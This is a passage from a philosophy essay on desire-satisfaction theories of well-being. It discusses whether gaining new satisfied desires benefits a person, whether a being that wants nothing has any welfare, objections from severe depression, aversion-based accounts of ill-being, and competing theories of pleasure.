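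On the reactive side, Dietz starts from the idea that changing our desires to suit the world is a kind of cheating. The world is supposed to fit our desires, whereas our beliefs are supposed to fit the world. Someone who rearranged the furniture to make his beliefs about it true would have missed the point of having true beliefs. Similarly, something seems to have gone wrong if we satisfy our desires by learning to want whatever we were going to get.

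Connie Rosati makes a related point about people who come to care about all sorts of things after hypnosis or religious indoctrination. A proactive theorist can say that these things now fit such a person because she wants them. Rosati answers that they don't suit her, and that "she has been made to fit them". This connects with Railton's idea that what is good for a person cannot be alien to her, and with the value of autonomy. The point is strong for hypnosis but weaker for birdwatching, which also changes what a person wants but does not usually alienate her from herself.

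Dietz's deepest reason is that the proactive view conflicts with the subjectivity that usually attracts people to desire theories, on which nothing is good for you unless you care about it. On the proactive view, having satisfied desires is good for you whether or not you want more of them. It treats them as goods to accumulate, as an objective theory might treat pleasure or knowledge. The reactive view avoids this, and it also fits David Hume's idea that reason serves the desires people happen to have and cannot determine which new ones they should acquire. But Hume's idea doesn't rule out the proactive view, because Otto might still be better off if he became interested in birds, even if reason can't determine that he should.

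### The drug and the red tree

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example against counting the satisfaction of new desires as a benefit. You are injected with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, though it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You never have to wait, because you have ample supplies. The injections bring no pleasure, and you spend the rest of each day as you would have without the drug.

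Parfit doubted that anyone would want this addiction, but it looks beneficial if we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones. Suppose your desire for the drug has a strength of 10 each morning, and you also wish, with a strength of 3, that you were not addicted. You then gain 7 a day, or 2,555 a year. An antifrustrationist counts a loss of 3 a day, and strictly a little more, because your desire for the drug is unsatisfied for the few minutes between waking and the injection.

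Parfit's own solution was to count only global desires, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. You would prefer overall not to be an addict, so your desire for the drug each morning would not count. Heathwood objects that some people live in the moment and have no global desires, and that animals can't have them, yet their lives don't all seem worthless. He makes the same objection to counting only desires that a person wants to have.

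Heathwood replies to the drug case by asking whether the drug appeals to you. If you are merely disposed to inject it, as Quinn's man is disposed to turn on radios, you have only a behavioural desire, and satisfying it does not benefit you. If the drug attracts you and you go on liking what it does, you are better off for having it. He thinks the case is then like discovering a new food, apart from the word "addictive".

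In a later discussion Heathwood also questions whether the case is possible. You are supposed to want the injection very strongly, know that you are having it, go on wanting it while you have it, and still get no pleasure from it. But on the theory of pleasure that Parfit favoured, an experience that you want to be having is pleasant. If the injection is pleasant, the addiction resembles a morning coffee habit with an unlimited supply. Heathwood grants that you also wish you were not addicted, but he compares this wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left by a strict religious upbringing. It would be best to lose the aversion, and next best to enjoy the pleasures despite it.

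This is a good reply to Parfit's use of the drug case. It succeeds by making the case less like one in which a person only gains a new desire.

Fehige's example is harder to explain away. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and then give Kate a pill that makes her wish that the tree were red. Have we done her a favour? No addiction distorts our judgement here, and Kate doesn't have to wait, because the tree is red before she takes the pill. If welfare is the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, she gains the full strength of the desire, whereas on antifrustrationism she gains nothing.

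A desire theorist could say that Kate benefits only if she knows about the tree. If she knows and the thought of it delights her, it is less obvious that the pill did nothing for her. But if she knows and feels nothing, the pill seems pointless. Perhaps a new satisfied desire benefits someone only when she finds its object attractive and is aware of having it. That would explain the cases of both Kate and the birdwatcher, though a hedonist can explain them just as well.

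### Can a desire theory count only existing desires?

The reactive view gives the natural verdict on Kate's pill, but Dietz argues that it is surprisingly hard to turn into a theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Perhaps the hypnosis doesn't benefit her, but once she has the desire, owning the book surely does. Now suppose a bystander who knows the hypnotist's plan but can't stop him orders a copy to arrive once she wants it. The bystander surely benefits her too. A reactive theorist therefore has to say that the book is good for her because she wants it, even though acquiring that desire did her no good.

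Antifrustrationism allows for all of this. The hypnotist creates a desire that would be bad to leave frustrated, and the book satisfies it. But Dietz thinks the view is far too pessimistic, because it implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for someone than never having been born, and that a single frustrated desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts these implications. Dietz also thinks that antifrustrationism misses the spirit of the reactive view, because it treats frustration as an objective evil to avoid, as some hedonists treat pain. This second complaint should worry only people who adopted the reactive view for its subjectivism, not those who simply think that Kate's pill does her no good.

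Another option is to exclude desires that arose in the wrong way, such as through hypnosis or advertising. But then the woman would gain nothing from owning the book even after she had come to want it. The theory would also still count any new satisfied desire that arose in an acceptable way as a benefit, so it would not really be reactive. In any case, Heathwood argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that artificially aroused desires do not threaten the ordinary desire theory.

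One could instead judge every possible life by the desires that the person *actually* has. If the hypnotist never acts, then acting would not have benefited the woman, because she doesn't actually want the book. But if he does hypnotise her and give her the book, this view implies that giving it to her without the hypnosis would have benefited her just as much, even though she would not have wanted it. Heathwood gives a more ordinary counterexample. You have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but you would love it if you did. If only your actual desires count, you are better off with your usual dull dinner.

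Heathwood also describes a "Brand-New Life", in which you move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with strangers for friends and a career you have no interest in, and a pill gradually makes you want all of it. If we judge the two lives by your actual desires, the new life would be worse than your present one if you turned it down, but better if you accepted it. Heathwood instead judges each life by the desires the person would have while living it. He therefore accepts that the new life would be better for him, because it satisfies far more desires. He would still refuse it, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

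Excluding *future* desires lets the reactive theorist give the right answer both before and after the hypnosis. But it also implies that saving money now for something you will want later does you no good unless you already care. The bystander who orders the book in advance would no longer benefit the woman, and how well a whole life went would depend on when it was assessed. Counting only the desires that a well-informed version of the person would endorse doesn't help either. If this means her present self, future desires are excluded again. If it includes her future self, that self will probably endorse the desires she has by then.

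Dietz thinks that a reactive theorist who rejects antifrustrationism would do best to make welfare relative to whoever is judging it. A desire does not count from the standpoint of someone who is deciding whether to create it, but it counts from everyone else's. So the hypnotist can't regard the hypnosis as a benefit, while the bystander can regard the book as one. But this view has serious drawbacks. A man's life might be going well from your standpoint and badly from mine, only because you have more influence over what he wants. It is also strange that a view meant to respect the woman's point of view implies that, if she has no control over the hypnosis, she should regard it as good for her even when the hypnotist should not.

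### Reasons for keeping the desires we have

Perhaps the reactive view is really about what people should do. Dale Dorsey proposes that you have a self-interested reason to do something only if it would promote what you want independently of doing it. He imagines a man who could pursue his Olympic ambitions, with mixed success, or take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey allows that the pill could leave him better off, but thinks he has no self-interested reason to take it.

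Dietz finds this position unstable. Dorsey calls it a terrible tragedy to end up content with shuffleboard, and anyone who agrees is surely thinking that the man would be worse off. If he really would be better off, it is hard to see why self-interest would give him no reason to accept. He may have other reasons to refuse, such as being true to himself, but he would have to weigh them against the gain in welfare.

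Yu, in *Hidden Desires*, gives a simpler counterexample to Dorsey. A man badly wants to be taller, but nothing can make him taller. If he came to want to be exactly the height he is, he would replace a frustrated desire with a satisfied one. He plainly has a self-interested reason to do that. The example also counts against the idea that fitting our desires to the world is always cheating.

Yu would keep the ordinary desire theory and consider more carefully what the people in the examples want. In another of Dorsey's cases, a pilot called Faith can become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that replaces this desire with an equally strong desire to be what she already is. It seems that she should become an astronaut, although satisfying either desire would count equally. Yu replies that a realistic Faith also has other desires that the pill would frustrate, such as to keep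 the desires that are central to who she is and not to have her mind changed artificially.

That is probably true of most people, and it may also explain much of our unease about Kate's pill. But the verdict then depends on what else a person happens to want. If Faith had none of these other desires, the two choices would be equally good for her. Otto has no desires that a pill could frustrate, so Yu's reply gives no reason against giving him one.

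### Desires that are satisfied from the start

Hemmerich's main objection is to any rule on which new satisfied desires are good for people, which includes every rule in the table except antifrustrationism. He calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when it forms, such as the desire that 1 + 1 equal 2 or an adult's desire to live past the age of five. At school he learned Euler's identity, $e^{i\pi} + 1 = 0$, and wanted something so beautiful to be true, which it already was. He says he still wants it to be true now that he has seen proofs, because he would be disappointed to find out that it was false.

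If preferences survive the knowledge that they are satisfied, as they seem to, then a person can easily acquire any number of satisfied desires. Hemmerich imagines that Gertrude, on turning 80, forms a desire to live past 70, then further desires to live past 65, 60, 55 and so on. It seems absurd that her welfare should rise each time. A pill that made Otto want each of a thousand true sums to come out as it does would raise his balance from 0 to 1,000, well above C's 95.

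Desire theorists could refuse to count desires that are trivially satisfied. But suppose that, a second before her fiftieth birthday, Dorothy forms a desire to live past 50. Her desire would count, though it would not have counted if she had formed it a second later. Theorists could handle Dorothy's case by also excluding desires that are almost certain to come true without anyone's effort, but this would exclude too much. Eve longs to see her friend Florence, and by chance they are on the same train and will meet when they get off. Seeing Florence is surely good for Eve, even though neither of them arranged it.

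Heathwood's distinction between attraction and behaviour is more promising. In his example, Lois hears other museum visitors say they wouldn't want to be eaten by a dinosaur, and decides that she wouldn't either. She would pay more to avoid being eaten than for almost anything else she wants that day, so her desire is very strong in the behavioural sense. But she can't get excited about a danger so remote, and she is no better off for having thought of it. The same goes for blue apples.

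Hemmerich accepts this reply for Lois but not for Euler's identity, which did attract him. For Gertrude, he stipulates that she forms her desires without feeling glad or grateful to have lived so long. Heathwood can object that, on his account, if something attracts you and you believe that you have it, you are pleased about it. So if Gertrude feels no gladness, passing 70 doesn't attract her, and her desire doesn't count. If it does attract her, she is pleased about it, and it isn't absurd to think that she is slightly better off.

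A theorist who adds up satisfactions still needs some way to avoid counting one thing twice. Anyone who has lived past 70 has also lived past 65, and it would be odd if Gertrude could double her benefit by being pleased about both. The thousand sums don't raise this problem, because they are separate truths. A man who woke up delighted by each of them might well have a better morning than Otto. If he wanted them all to be true but took no delight in any of them, it is hard to see how he would be better off than Otto.

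## Is a being that wants nothing at zero, or has it no welfare at all?

Otto and a stone both score zero on the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, so we can't tell from that score whether Otto has a neutral level of welfare this morning or no level at all.

The difference matters when we compare his present state with others. Suppose he would be at 6 if his daughter got him interested in birds, and at −4 if he caught an illness and hated it. If he is at zero now, the new interest would raise his welfare by 6 and the illness would lower it by 4. If he has no level now, he could still come to do well or badly, but neither change would raise or lower his welfare, because there is no starting level to compare with.

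Whether a period without desires has zero welfare or no welfare level matters less when comparing whole lives. Neither kind of period adds anything to a life's total, so Otto's life would contain more good with the birds than without them either way. The choice matters most for a being that never wants anything, since it has no better or worse periods to add up.

### What makes someone a welfare subject?

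A desire theorist could count a being as a welfare subject if it has desires now, if it has had them, or if it could have them. These tests give different results.

| Being | Has desires now | Has had desires | Could have desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto this morning | no | yes | probably |
| A newborn who has not yet wanted anything | no | no | yes |
| A man whose brain injury has permanently ended all desire | no | yes | no |
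| A stone | no | no | no |

If only present desires count, Otto stopped being a welfare subject overnight, and he would become one again as soon as he wanted to hear a blackbird. It seems wrong that he could lose and regain that status so easily. If past desires are enough, Otto still qualifies but the newborn doesn't, although things can surely go well or badly for a newborn. The dead would qualify too, unless we add that a welfare subject must be alive.

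Ability seems the best of the three tests. It fits Luper's view that a being has a welfare level only while it has the capacity for goods or evils. On this test, Otto is at zero if he could want things again, and the man with the injury has no level. The test is vague in borderline cases, because it doesn't settle how much treatment a person can need before his ability to want things counts as lost rather than blocked.

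But being a welfare subject doesn't make anyone well or badly off. If only frustrated desires can put a person below zero, someone who wants nothing is never below zero, whichever test we use. That may be acceptable for Otto, but it is much harder to accept for someone who wants nothing because of depression.

### Frankl's prisoners

In *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, Tully (2017) argues that severe depression refutes the desire theory. He starts with the version on which a person's welfare at a given time depends on what she actually wants, at that time, for that time.

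Depression often involves anhedonia, which can be a loss of motivation, a loss of enjoyment, or both. Some depressed people expect to enjoy nothing but still enjoy things when they get them, so they may still want them. When people lose enjoyment too, Tully thinks the two losses reinforce each other. A person gets less pleasure from her usual activities, so she expects less from them, which makes her less motivated to do them, until they seem pointless. By then she has lost her desires, whether desire is a disposition to act or to feel.

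Tully's main example comes from Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps. Frankl described prisoners who one day would not leave their bunks for roll call or work, and who stopped bothering about meals or washing. Threats had no effect, and they accepted punishments "dully and indifferently, without seeming to feel them". Tully calls a total loss of desire like this "complete conative collapse".

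1. A severely depressed person can lose every desire.
2. On the desire theory, only frustrated desires make a person badly off.
3. So the desire theory implies that such a person is not badly off.
4. But Frankl's prisoners were very badly off.
5. So the desire theory is false.

Tully also thinks the theory has no grounds for treating the prisoners as welfare subjects. It would follow that a beating from the guards did not make them worse off, and that rescue would not have made them better off.

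The ability test doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a prisoner could still have recovered, so that his welfare was zero rather than nonexistent. As long as he remained indifferent to everything, a beating would frustrate no desire and a rescue would satisfy none, so neither would move his welfare from zero.

A desire theorist can take into account the desires that a prisoner who wanted nothing might have had later. If he had been freed and recovered, he might have had thirty years of satisfied desires, so freeing him would have been very good for him over his whole life. Similarly, a beating that left him lame would have harmed him later, when he wanted to walk. But if he was going to die the next morning without ever wanting anything again, the theory implies that it made no difference to his welfare whether he was beaten or cared for on his last evening.

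Tully considers a desire theorist who accepts that nothing further could go badly for these prisoners. She can still say that the Nazis did them a monstrous injustice and harmed them gravely in bringing them to this state. Tully admits that he has no conclusive argument against her view, but he can't believe it. He adds that, on her view, it would no longer have been wrong to beat them if facts about welfare alone determine what is right. He also doesn't think she can compare them to the dead, who may no longer exist to be harmed, or to patients in a persistent vegetative state, since the prisoners were awake and aware of their surroundings.

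Someone might instead use the desire theory to explain only what makes life go *well*, and use another theory to explain what makes it go badly. Tully replies that being well off and being badly off are opposites, so we should expect their causes to be opposites too. Otherwise a person could be very well off and very badly off at once. And the restricted theory would still imply that nothing could benefit the prisoners.

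The example is less clear than the argument needs. Frankl reported how the prisoners behaved, and someone who refuses to get up may want very much to be left alone. Starvation and exhaustion might also explain why they no longer responded to threats. Tully could answer that a total loss of desire is at least possible, and that a theory of welfare should cover possible cases. But then we have to imagine a person who doesn't mind anything, and it is hard to think about a concentration camp without imagining suffering.

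Tully also points out that no healthy person would change places with these apathetic prisoners. That shows only that their condition was worse than a healthy life, which would be true even at zero. He sets aside whether other prisoners might reasonably have changed places with them, given that they no longer seemed to feel pain. If that would have been reasonable, the apathetic state was less bad than ordinary life in the camp, but it could still have been below zero.

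### Few desires, nearly all satisfied

Spaid (2020) makes a related objection that doesn't depend on anyone losing every desire. In his account, people with clinical depression are like Hemmerich's Anna, who wanted only to lie in bed. They want very few things and have almost all of them. The desire theory therefore seems to imply that they are relatively well off.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, quotes one of Spaid's examples. Jane knows that she is depressed and that treatment would restore the desires and joys of a normal life. She refuses it because she believes nothing is worth doing and so sees no point in regaining the desire to live.

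Suppose Jane has only two desires, to stay in bed (strength 2) and to have some quiet (strength 1), and both are satisfied. Her balance is 3. A busy woman whose satisfied desires have a total strength of 40 and whose frustrated desires total 45 has a balance of −5, so the theory implies that she is worse off than Jane. She might well be having a bad year, but few people would trade it for Jane's.

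Jane's score, like Anna's, seems too high, but Jane is clearly a welfare subject. This makes Spaid's objection harder to dismiss than Tully's in one respect, because a desire theorist can't reply that Jane has no welfare to measure.

Mariqueo-Russell suggests that people like Jane may want to be badly off, perhaps because they think they are worth very little. This would explain why she refuses treatment, when someone merely indifferent might have accepted it. Her desire to be badly off would then be keeping her from satisfying other, stronger desires. That may be true of some people, but he concedes that a general desire to be badly off is somewhat contrived. It also doesn't fit what Jane says. She refuses because she thinks the treatment would achieve nothing worth having, and a person can think that without wanting to be badly off.

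### Do depressed people still have desires?

Mariqueo-Russell mainly replies that depression often takes away people's motivation but leaves their desires in place. He cites the testimony of a man who dreaded his son's wedding because strong emotions, good or bad, set off his depression. The man had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it to prepare for the wedding. When the day came, he couldn't get out of bed, and he said it broke his heart.

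This man clearly wanted to go very much, and his desire was frustrated. To explain his case, we have to give up the assumption that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Mariqueo-Russell thinks we have other reasons to give it up. People forget to pay off a credit card although they want to avoid the fine, and a flash of road rage can motivate someone more than anything she cares about.

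This seems right about a great deal of severe depression, and it means that many depressed people have far more frustrated desires than their behaviour suggests. It doesn't help with people who report no such heartbreak. A desire theorist could say that depression *masks* their desires: they are still disposed to be glad at the thought of freedom, or to work for it, but their illness stops these dispositions from showing. In support of this, many people who recover find that they want the same things as before, and it would be strange if they had rebuilt all those desires from nothing.

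Tully doubts that this proves much. Some desires never come back, and recovery is often slow enough for people to form new ones. He also asks whether satisfying a masked desire benefits anyone. Suppose he is mildly depressed and has lost his taste for lasagna, his favourite food. A friend makes him some, and he can taste it but gets no pleasure from it. The lasagna doesn't seem to have benefited him, and it doesn't seem that he would have been harmed if his friend hadn't made it.

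Mariqueo-Russell answers that Tully may want to *enjoy* lasagna, in which case eating it without pleasure doesn't satisfy his desire. The desire theorist can then say that the meal does Tully no good because his desire is frustrated. But not all desires are for enjoyment. Otto wanted his daughter to be settled in a trade, not merely to enjoy the thought of it.

That exception causes trouble, because if masked desires count when they are frustrated, they should also count when they are satisfied. Tully quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel. When it came out, to good reviews, he was depressed and felt only "nullity". If his desire to publish was merely masked, then it was satisfied, and the theory should count that as a large benefit to him even though he felt nothing. A depressed person with a successful career and healthy children could have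 welfare well above zero. The theorist could avoid this by counting satisfied desires only when people are attracted to what they have, but masked desires were supposed to matter even when the person feels no attraction.

Some people's desires may also be gone, not just hidden. Tully compares these people to a vase that no longer breaks when dropped because its microscopic structure has changed, and so has probably lost its fragility. If neurological damage has destroyed whatever in the brain supported a person's desires, no desires remain to be masked. On the reward-learning theory of desire, even someone who can neither act nor feel might have desires, but Tully doubts that satisfying a desire with no necessary link to motivation or pleasure could be good for anyone.

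Mariqueo-Russell argues that when people have really lost every desire, depression harms them by making them less able to form and satisfy new ones, just as death may harm people by depriving them of a future. A woman whose welfare is zero with depression and would have been 40 without it is 40 worse off. He accepts that this makes her worse off but not badly off. But he thinks theories of welfare have to get the typical cases right, and that a total loss of desire is not typical. He also thinks a person who truly wants nothing seems to be in a better position than someone with many frustrated desires.

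### Depression without feeling

Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only in affectless depression, in which the person has no emotional experiences, and that this weakens the objection. Most people who feel despair presumably want it to stop, so they have a frustrated desire. A person who wants nothing would have to feel no despair, sadness or even distress at being numb.

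Yu seems right that this weakens the objection. Much of what makes depression so obviously terrible is how it feels, and we have to set that aside when we judge these people. If Frankl's prisoners really felt neither pleasure nor pain, hedonists can't say that they were badly off either. So if their condition is a counterexample to the desire theory, it is also one to hedonism.

Tully suggests that an objective list theory could do better, since the prisoners lacked most of the goods of life and had many of the bad things. A lack of goods such as friendship and knowledge could put a person at zero, but the theory can put her below zero only if its list also includes something that is bad in itself, whether or not she minds it, such as degradation or the ruin of her abilities.

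Yu also holds that people with affectless depression probably still have masked desires, and that frustrating these desires is bad for them. Solomon's novel is a problem for this claim too, unless Yu can explain why satisfying a masked desire isn't as good for a person as frustrating it is bad.

### Second-order, idealised and past desires

Perhaps a depressed person has lost her ordinary desires but still wants to have them. Tully agrees that this is often true in milder cases, where people badly want to want things again. But he points out that many animals can become depressed, and they probably can't have desires about their desires. If mistreatment reduced a dog to the state Frankl described, that would surely be bad for the dog.

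A desire theorist could also appeal to what a person *would* want for herself if she were fully informed and rational. A better-informed version of a prisoner might want him to be free. Tully replies that this version would know that the war is nearly over and that there will be opportunities afterwards, but wouldn't care about any of that if the prisoner himself didn't. This reply relies on Hume's view that beliefs and reasoning can't produce intrinsic desires by themselves. Someone who thinks that a rational person must care about her own future would reject it, but she would then be relying on a claim about what people ought to care about. Much of the appeal of the desire theory was that it didn't need such a claim.

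The adviser could use the prisoner's past desires, such as his wish to be with his family, but Forrester argues, with the example of the childhood astronaut, that satisfying a desire someone has outgrown does her no good. Tully adds that if abandoned desires still counted, people would also suffer many harms from unachieved childhood ambitions, and Epicurus's advice to give up desires that are hard to satisfy would be useless.

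A desire theorist could count the desires a person lost through illness but not those she outgrew or gave up. This would explain why the prisoner is badly off and a contented adult who once wanted to be an astronaut is not. The suggestion seems promising, but it requires a way to tell illness from ordinary change. If we call a change an illness because it is bad for the person, we are using welfare to explain welfare. A medical definition would avoid this circularity, but it isn't obvious why a medical fact should decide which lost desires still matter.

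### Do aversions make life go badly?

So far, the desire theorist has assumed that if satisfied desires are good for people, frustrated ones are bad for them. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, tentatively argues that what is bad is getting something you are averse to. If $D(x)$ is the strength of a person's desire for $x$ and $A(x)$ the strength of her aversion to it, then a simple version of the view is

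$$W = \sum_{x \text{ obtains}} D(x) \;-\; \sum_{x \text{ obtains}} A(x).$$

This differs from the usual balance only if being averse to something is not the same as wanting it not to happen. Massin defined aversion as wanting something not to happen, but Heathwood gives a counterexample, a very simple animal that can taste what is in its mouth but can't think about anything that isn't happening. It can hate a taste, but it can't want the taste to be absent, because it can't form that idea. Heathwood grants that the difference disappears if we understand desire and aversion in terms of behaviour, since being disposed to stop something is the same as being disposed to bring about its absence. His argument concerns attraction and its opposite, which he thinks are what matter for welfare.

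Heathwood gives two everyday examples, a label in a shirt and a glass of beer. Sometimes he can feel the label on his neck and dislikes it. When he can't feel it, his aversion to the feeling makes him no better off than if he didn't care about it. This also deals with the blue apples from earlier, because on this view an aversion to something that never happens adds nothing to a person's welfare.

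The beer case is harder. You are on a train and hear a rumour that the train company is giving away your favourite beer. You would love one, but you won't mind at all if the rumour is false, and it is. Are you worse off than someone who never cared for beer? Heathwood at first thinks you are. But he suspects that we find it hard to imagine wanting something without minding its absence, so we imagine some disappointment without noticing. Given his verdict on the label, he leans towards the view that the missing beer is not bad for you, though he thinks reasonable people can disagree.

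Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, reaches a similar view from the fact that satisfying a desire and frustrating it can affect welfare by different amounts. He strongly wants not to be covered in ants. If he were covered in them, he would be much worse off than someone who didn't mind ants, but he gains very little from his usual freedom from ants, which he takes for granted. With other desires, satisfaction matters more, so that satisfying one adds 5 to welfare and frustrating it subtracts only 1. If a desire's strength alone determined both amounts, there could not be desires of both kinds. Pallies explains them as different mixtures of attraction and aversion.

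Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, gives a more general reason. Desire theorists usually agree with Railton that nothing can be good for you if it doesn't appeal to you at all. Kelley thinks they should also accept a "dissonance constraint", on which nothing can be bad for you in itself unless you have a negative attitude towards it. His example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the ability. If Jason hates the fact that he will never be one, that fact is bad for him. If he still wants to be an architect but is at peace with failing, he misses a benefit but suffers no harm.

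Aversions explain a good deal about depression. If Jane hates how she feels with a strength of 20, her score falls from 3 to −17, even though she wants very little and gets it. The depressed dog only has to be averse to the state it is in, which doesn't require any thoughts about its own desires.

But the aversion view doesn't help with someone who has no aversions either, because both sums are then empty and the score is again zero. Kelley's constraint makes the result stricter, because it implies that nothing, including a beating, can be bad in itself for a person who minds nothing. *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being* (Tiberius and DeYoung 2022) also uses aversions to explain why pain and nausea are bad, but treats a person so depressed that she has no goals or desires as a separate problem.

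Heathwood calls it "well-being neutral" not to care whether it is sunny, and Pallies gives indifference a value of 0, but both are describing indifference to one thing. Someone who doesn't care about the weather usually cares about other things, which give her a level of welfare, and the weather doesn't change that level. It doesn't follow that a being indifferent to everything has a level of zero. To show that it does, we still need a test of who counts as a welfare subject, such as the ability to have desires or aversions.

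### The sage and the depressed person

Imagine a sage who has given up every desire and is quietly content, and a depressed man who has lost every desire and feels nothing. Neither has a frustrated desire or an aversion to anything in their life, so a desire theory gives both a welfare of zero, provided they could come to want things again. Most people would still much rather be the sage. Deprivation doesn't explain this preference, because both lack the satisfied desires that an ordinary life would have contained.

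The sage's calm feels good, whereas the man feels numb. A theory that counts pleasure, either alone or alongside desire, can therefore put her above zero and leave him at zero. If he felt wretched instead, it could put him below. Tranquilism also concerns experience, but it can't separate them so easily. Gloor answered the case of depression by arguing that severe apathy contains an urgent need to feel different, but this man has no such need. His experience is free of craving, so tranquilism implies that it is as good as hers.

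The two may also differ in what they can appreciate. *Depression and the Good* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, describes a school choir trip to the Grand Canyon during the writer's first episode of depression. The canyon looked flat, like a painted background in an old film. According to the essay, depressed people can still believe that things are good and want good things for those they love, but they can't experience the goodness of anything. They are almost the reverse of the sage, who wants nothing from the canyon but can see that it is beautiful.

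A desire theorist might respond that the sage does have desires. If she is glad of the canyon and would be sorry to see it destroyed, she has a satisfied preference, which puts her welfare above zero. The depressed man lacks this preference, so on a desire theory the two differ in welfare. This response works for a sage with saturated preferences, but not for one who would be just as content whatever happened to the canyon. If the second sage's appreciation is good for her, it must be good in its own right rather than because it satisfies a desire.

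How a person came to want nothing doesn't seem to settle how well she is doing now, though it may affect whether we pity or admire her. The sage chose her condition, but a monk might choose the same training and end up numb, and his choice would not make the numbness good for him.

Suppose, finally, that the sage's calm involves no pleasant feeling and that she appreciates nothing. She might still be wise and have close friends, while the depressed man has lost touch with everyone and can barely think. An objective list theorist could rank her above him, but a desire theorist would have to say they are doing equally well.

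## Can a being that wants nothing feel pleasure or contentment?

The sage seemed better off than the depressed man because her calm felt good to her. But she had given up every desire, and on one well-known theory of pleasure, nothing feels good to someone who wants nothing. On other theories, she could feel as much pleasure as anyone else.

### Pleasure as an experience one wants

Suppose that on Otto's desireless morning his daughter puts a cup of coffee beside him, and he smells it. According to the desire theory of pleasure, the smell is pleasant if and only if, while he is smelling it, he wants that experience for its own sake. Heathwood, Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels hold views of this kind. Otto need not have wanted coffee beforehand, so the theory can account for unexpected pleasures. But if he wants nothing, he doesn't want to be smelling coffee, and the smell gives him no pleasure.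 If it does please him, he is no longer desireless, because he now wants to be smelling it.

The best argument for this theory is that pleasures as different as eating a hamburger and reading Shakespeare don't seem to share a common feeling. The same taste can also please one person and disgust another, or stop pleasing someone after the food makes her ill. The desire theorist can say that pleasant experiences are alike in that the person having them wants them.

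People want experiences for odd reasons, though. Someone curious about durian, a famously smelly fruit, may badly want to smell one, get exactly the experience she wanted, and find it vile. The distinction between behavioural wanting and genuine attraction helps explain this case. She was disposed to sniff the fruit, but its smell doesn't attract her while she smells it.

Heathwood takes another example from Justin Gosling. Gosling longs for a walk in the fresh air, but a depressed acquaintance needs company, so he visits him with a sinking heart. He chose the visit, but only the walk appealed to him. A person's choices show how strong her behavioural desires are, whereas the strength of an attraction is how much the thing appeals to her. A smoker who resists constant cravings for a month is miserable, even though he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense every day.

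As his answer to the case of Gertrude implied, Heathwood ties pleasure closely to attraction. If $A(p)$ means that someone is attracted to $p$ and $B(p)$ that she believes $p$, his view comes to

$$\text{she takes pleasure in } p \;\leftrightarrow\; A(p) \land B(p).$$

The desire theory of pleasure is hard to combine with the death-of-desire principle, the principle that nobody goes on desiring what they believe to be the case. If the principle covered attraction, the theory's two conditions for pleasure could never hold together, and nobody would ever take pleasure in anything. So we can't use the principle to argue that Otto wants nothing and then use the theory to argue that he feels no pleasure, unless we accept that nobody else does either. A desire theorist about pleasure has to allow that attraction can continue after it is satisfied, in which case a person who has everything he wants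 should have a great deal to enjoy.

### Pleasure as a feeling, or as enjoyment

A second theory is that pleasure is a felt quality of the experience itself. If the smell of coffee has that quality when Otto smells it, he feels pleasure, whether or not he wants anything. Defenders answer the point about variety by comparing pleasantness to loudness. A flute and a car horn sound very different, but both have a volume.

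The best argument for the felt-quality theory is that people seem to want pleasant experiences because they are pleasant. People who want to go on smelling coffee will probably tell you that it smells nice. On the desire theory it smells nice *because* they want to smell it, so its niceness can't be what makes them want it. A desire theorist can reply that the smell itself attracts people, without any further feeling of pleasure. This is fair, but it leaves the attraction looking rather arbitrary, and many people will still think that they like good smells for being pleasant.

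Like the desire theory, a third theory treats pleasure as an attitude, but it takes that attitude to be enjoying, which is different from wanting. Heathwood himself points out that you can want something you know you won't get but can't enjoy it, which is one reason to separate the two attitudes. This theory explains the variety of pleasures as easily as the desire theory does, and it allows Otto to enjoy his coffee. But the desire theorist can also explain the difference between enjoying and wanting, by adding belief to attraction as in the formula above.

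It is hard to find a case that would settle the matter. Suppose Otto seems to enjoy the smell, and doesn't mind when his daughter takes the cup away. Someone can be attracted to a thing without minding its loss, as with the free beer on the train, so Otto's reaction doesn't show that he enjoyed the smell without wanting it.

The desire theory also risks being circular. In explaining attraction, Heathwood says that we tend to view what attracts us "with pleasure or gusto". If we need the idea of pleasure to understand attraction, we can't use attraction to define pleasure. Heathwood thinks desire is more basic than pleasure, but adds that his theory of welfare would survive if attraction turned out to be definable in terms of pleasure.

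That reversal would not obviously allow Otto to feel pleasure. Suppose being attracted to coffee means being ready to enjoy it. Then if Otto would enjoy a cup, he is already attracted to coffee, and we were wrong to say that nothing appeals to him. A being to which nothing appeals can feel pleasure only if enjoyment and attraction are more independent than this. The felt-quality theory makes them independent, and so does the third theory if enjoying something involves no attraction to it.

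There is much less disagreement about behavioural wanting. All three theories allow someone to enjoy a thing without being disposed to pursue it, or to be disposed to pursue a thing without enjoying it. Heathwood imagines a perfectly cool being that plays chess to win, as the computer Deep Blue did, but doesn't find winning appealing or mind losing. He warns against picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who has feelings. He thinks that once we imagine the being correctly, we will agree that nothing, including winning, could be good for it, except in the metaphorical sense in which an oil change is good for a car. This being wants a lot in the behavioural sense but enjoys nothing. Experiments on rats have produced what looks quite like the opposite, a being that seeks nothing but enjoys whatever comes its way.

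### Rats that like sugar but don't look for it

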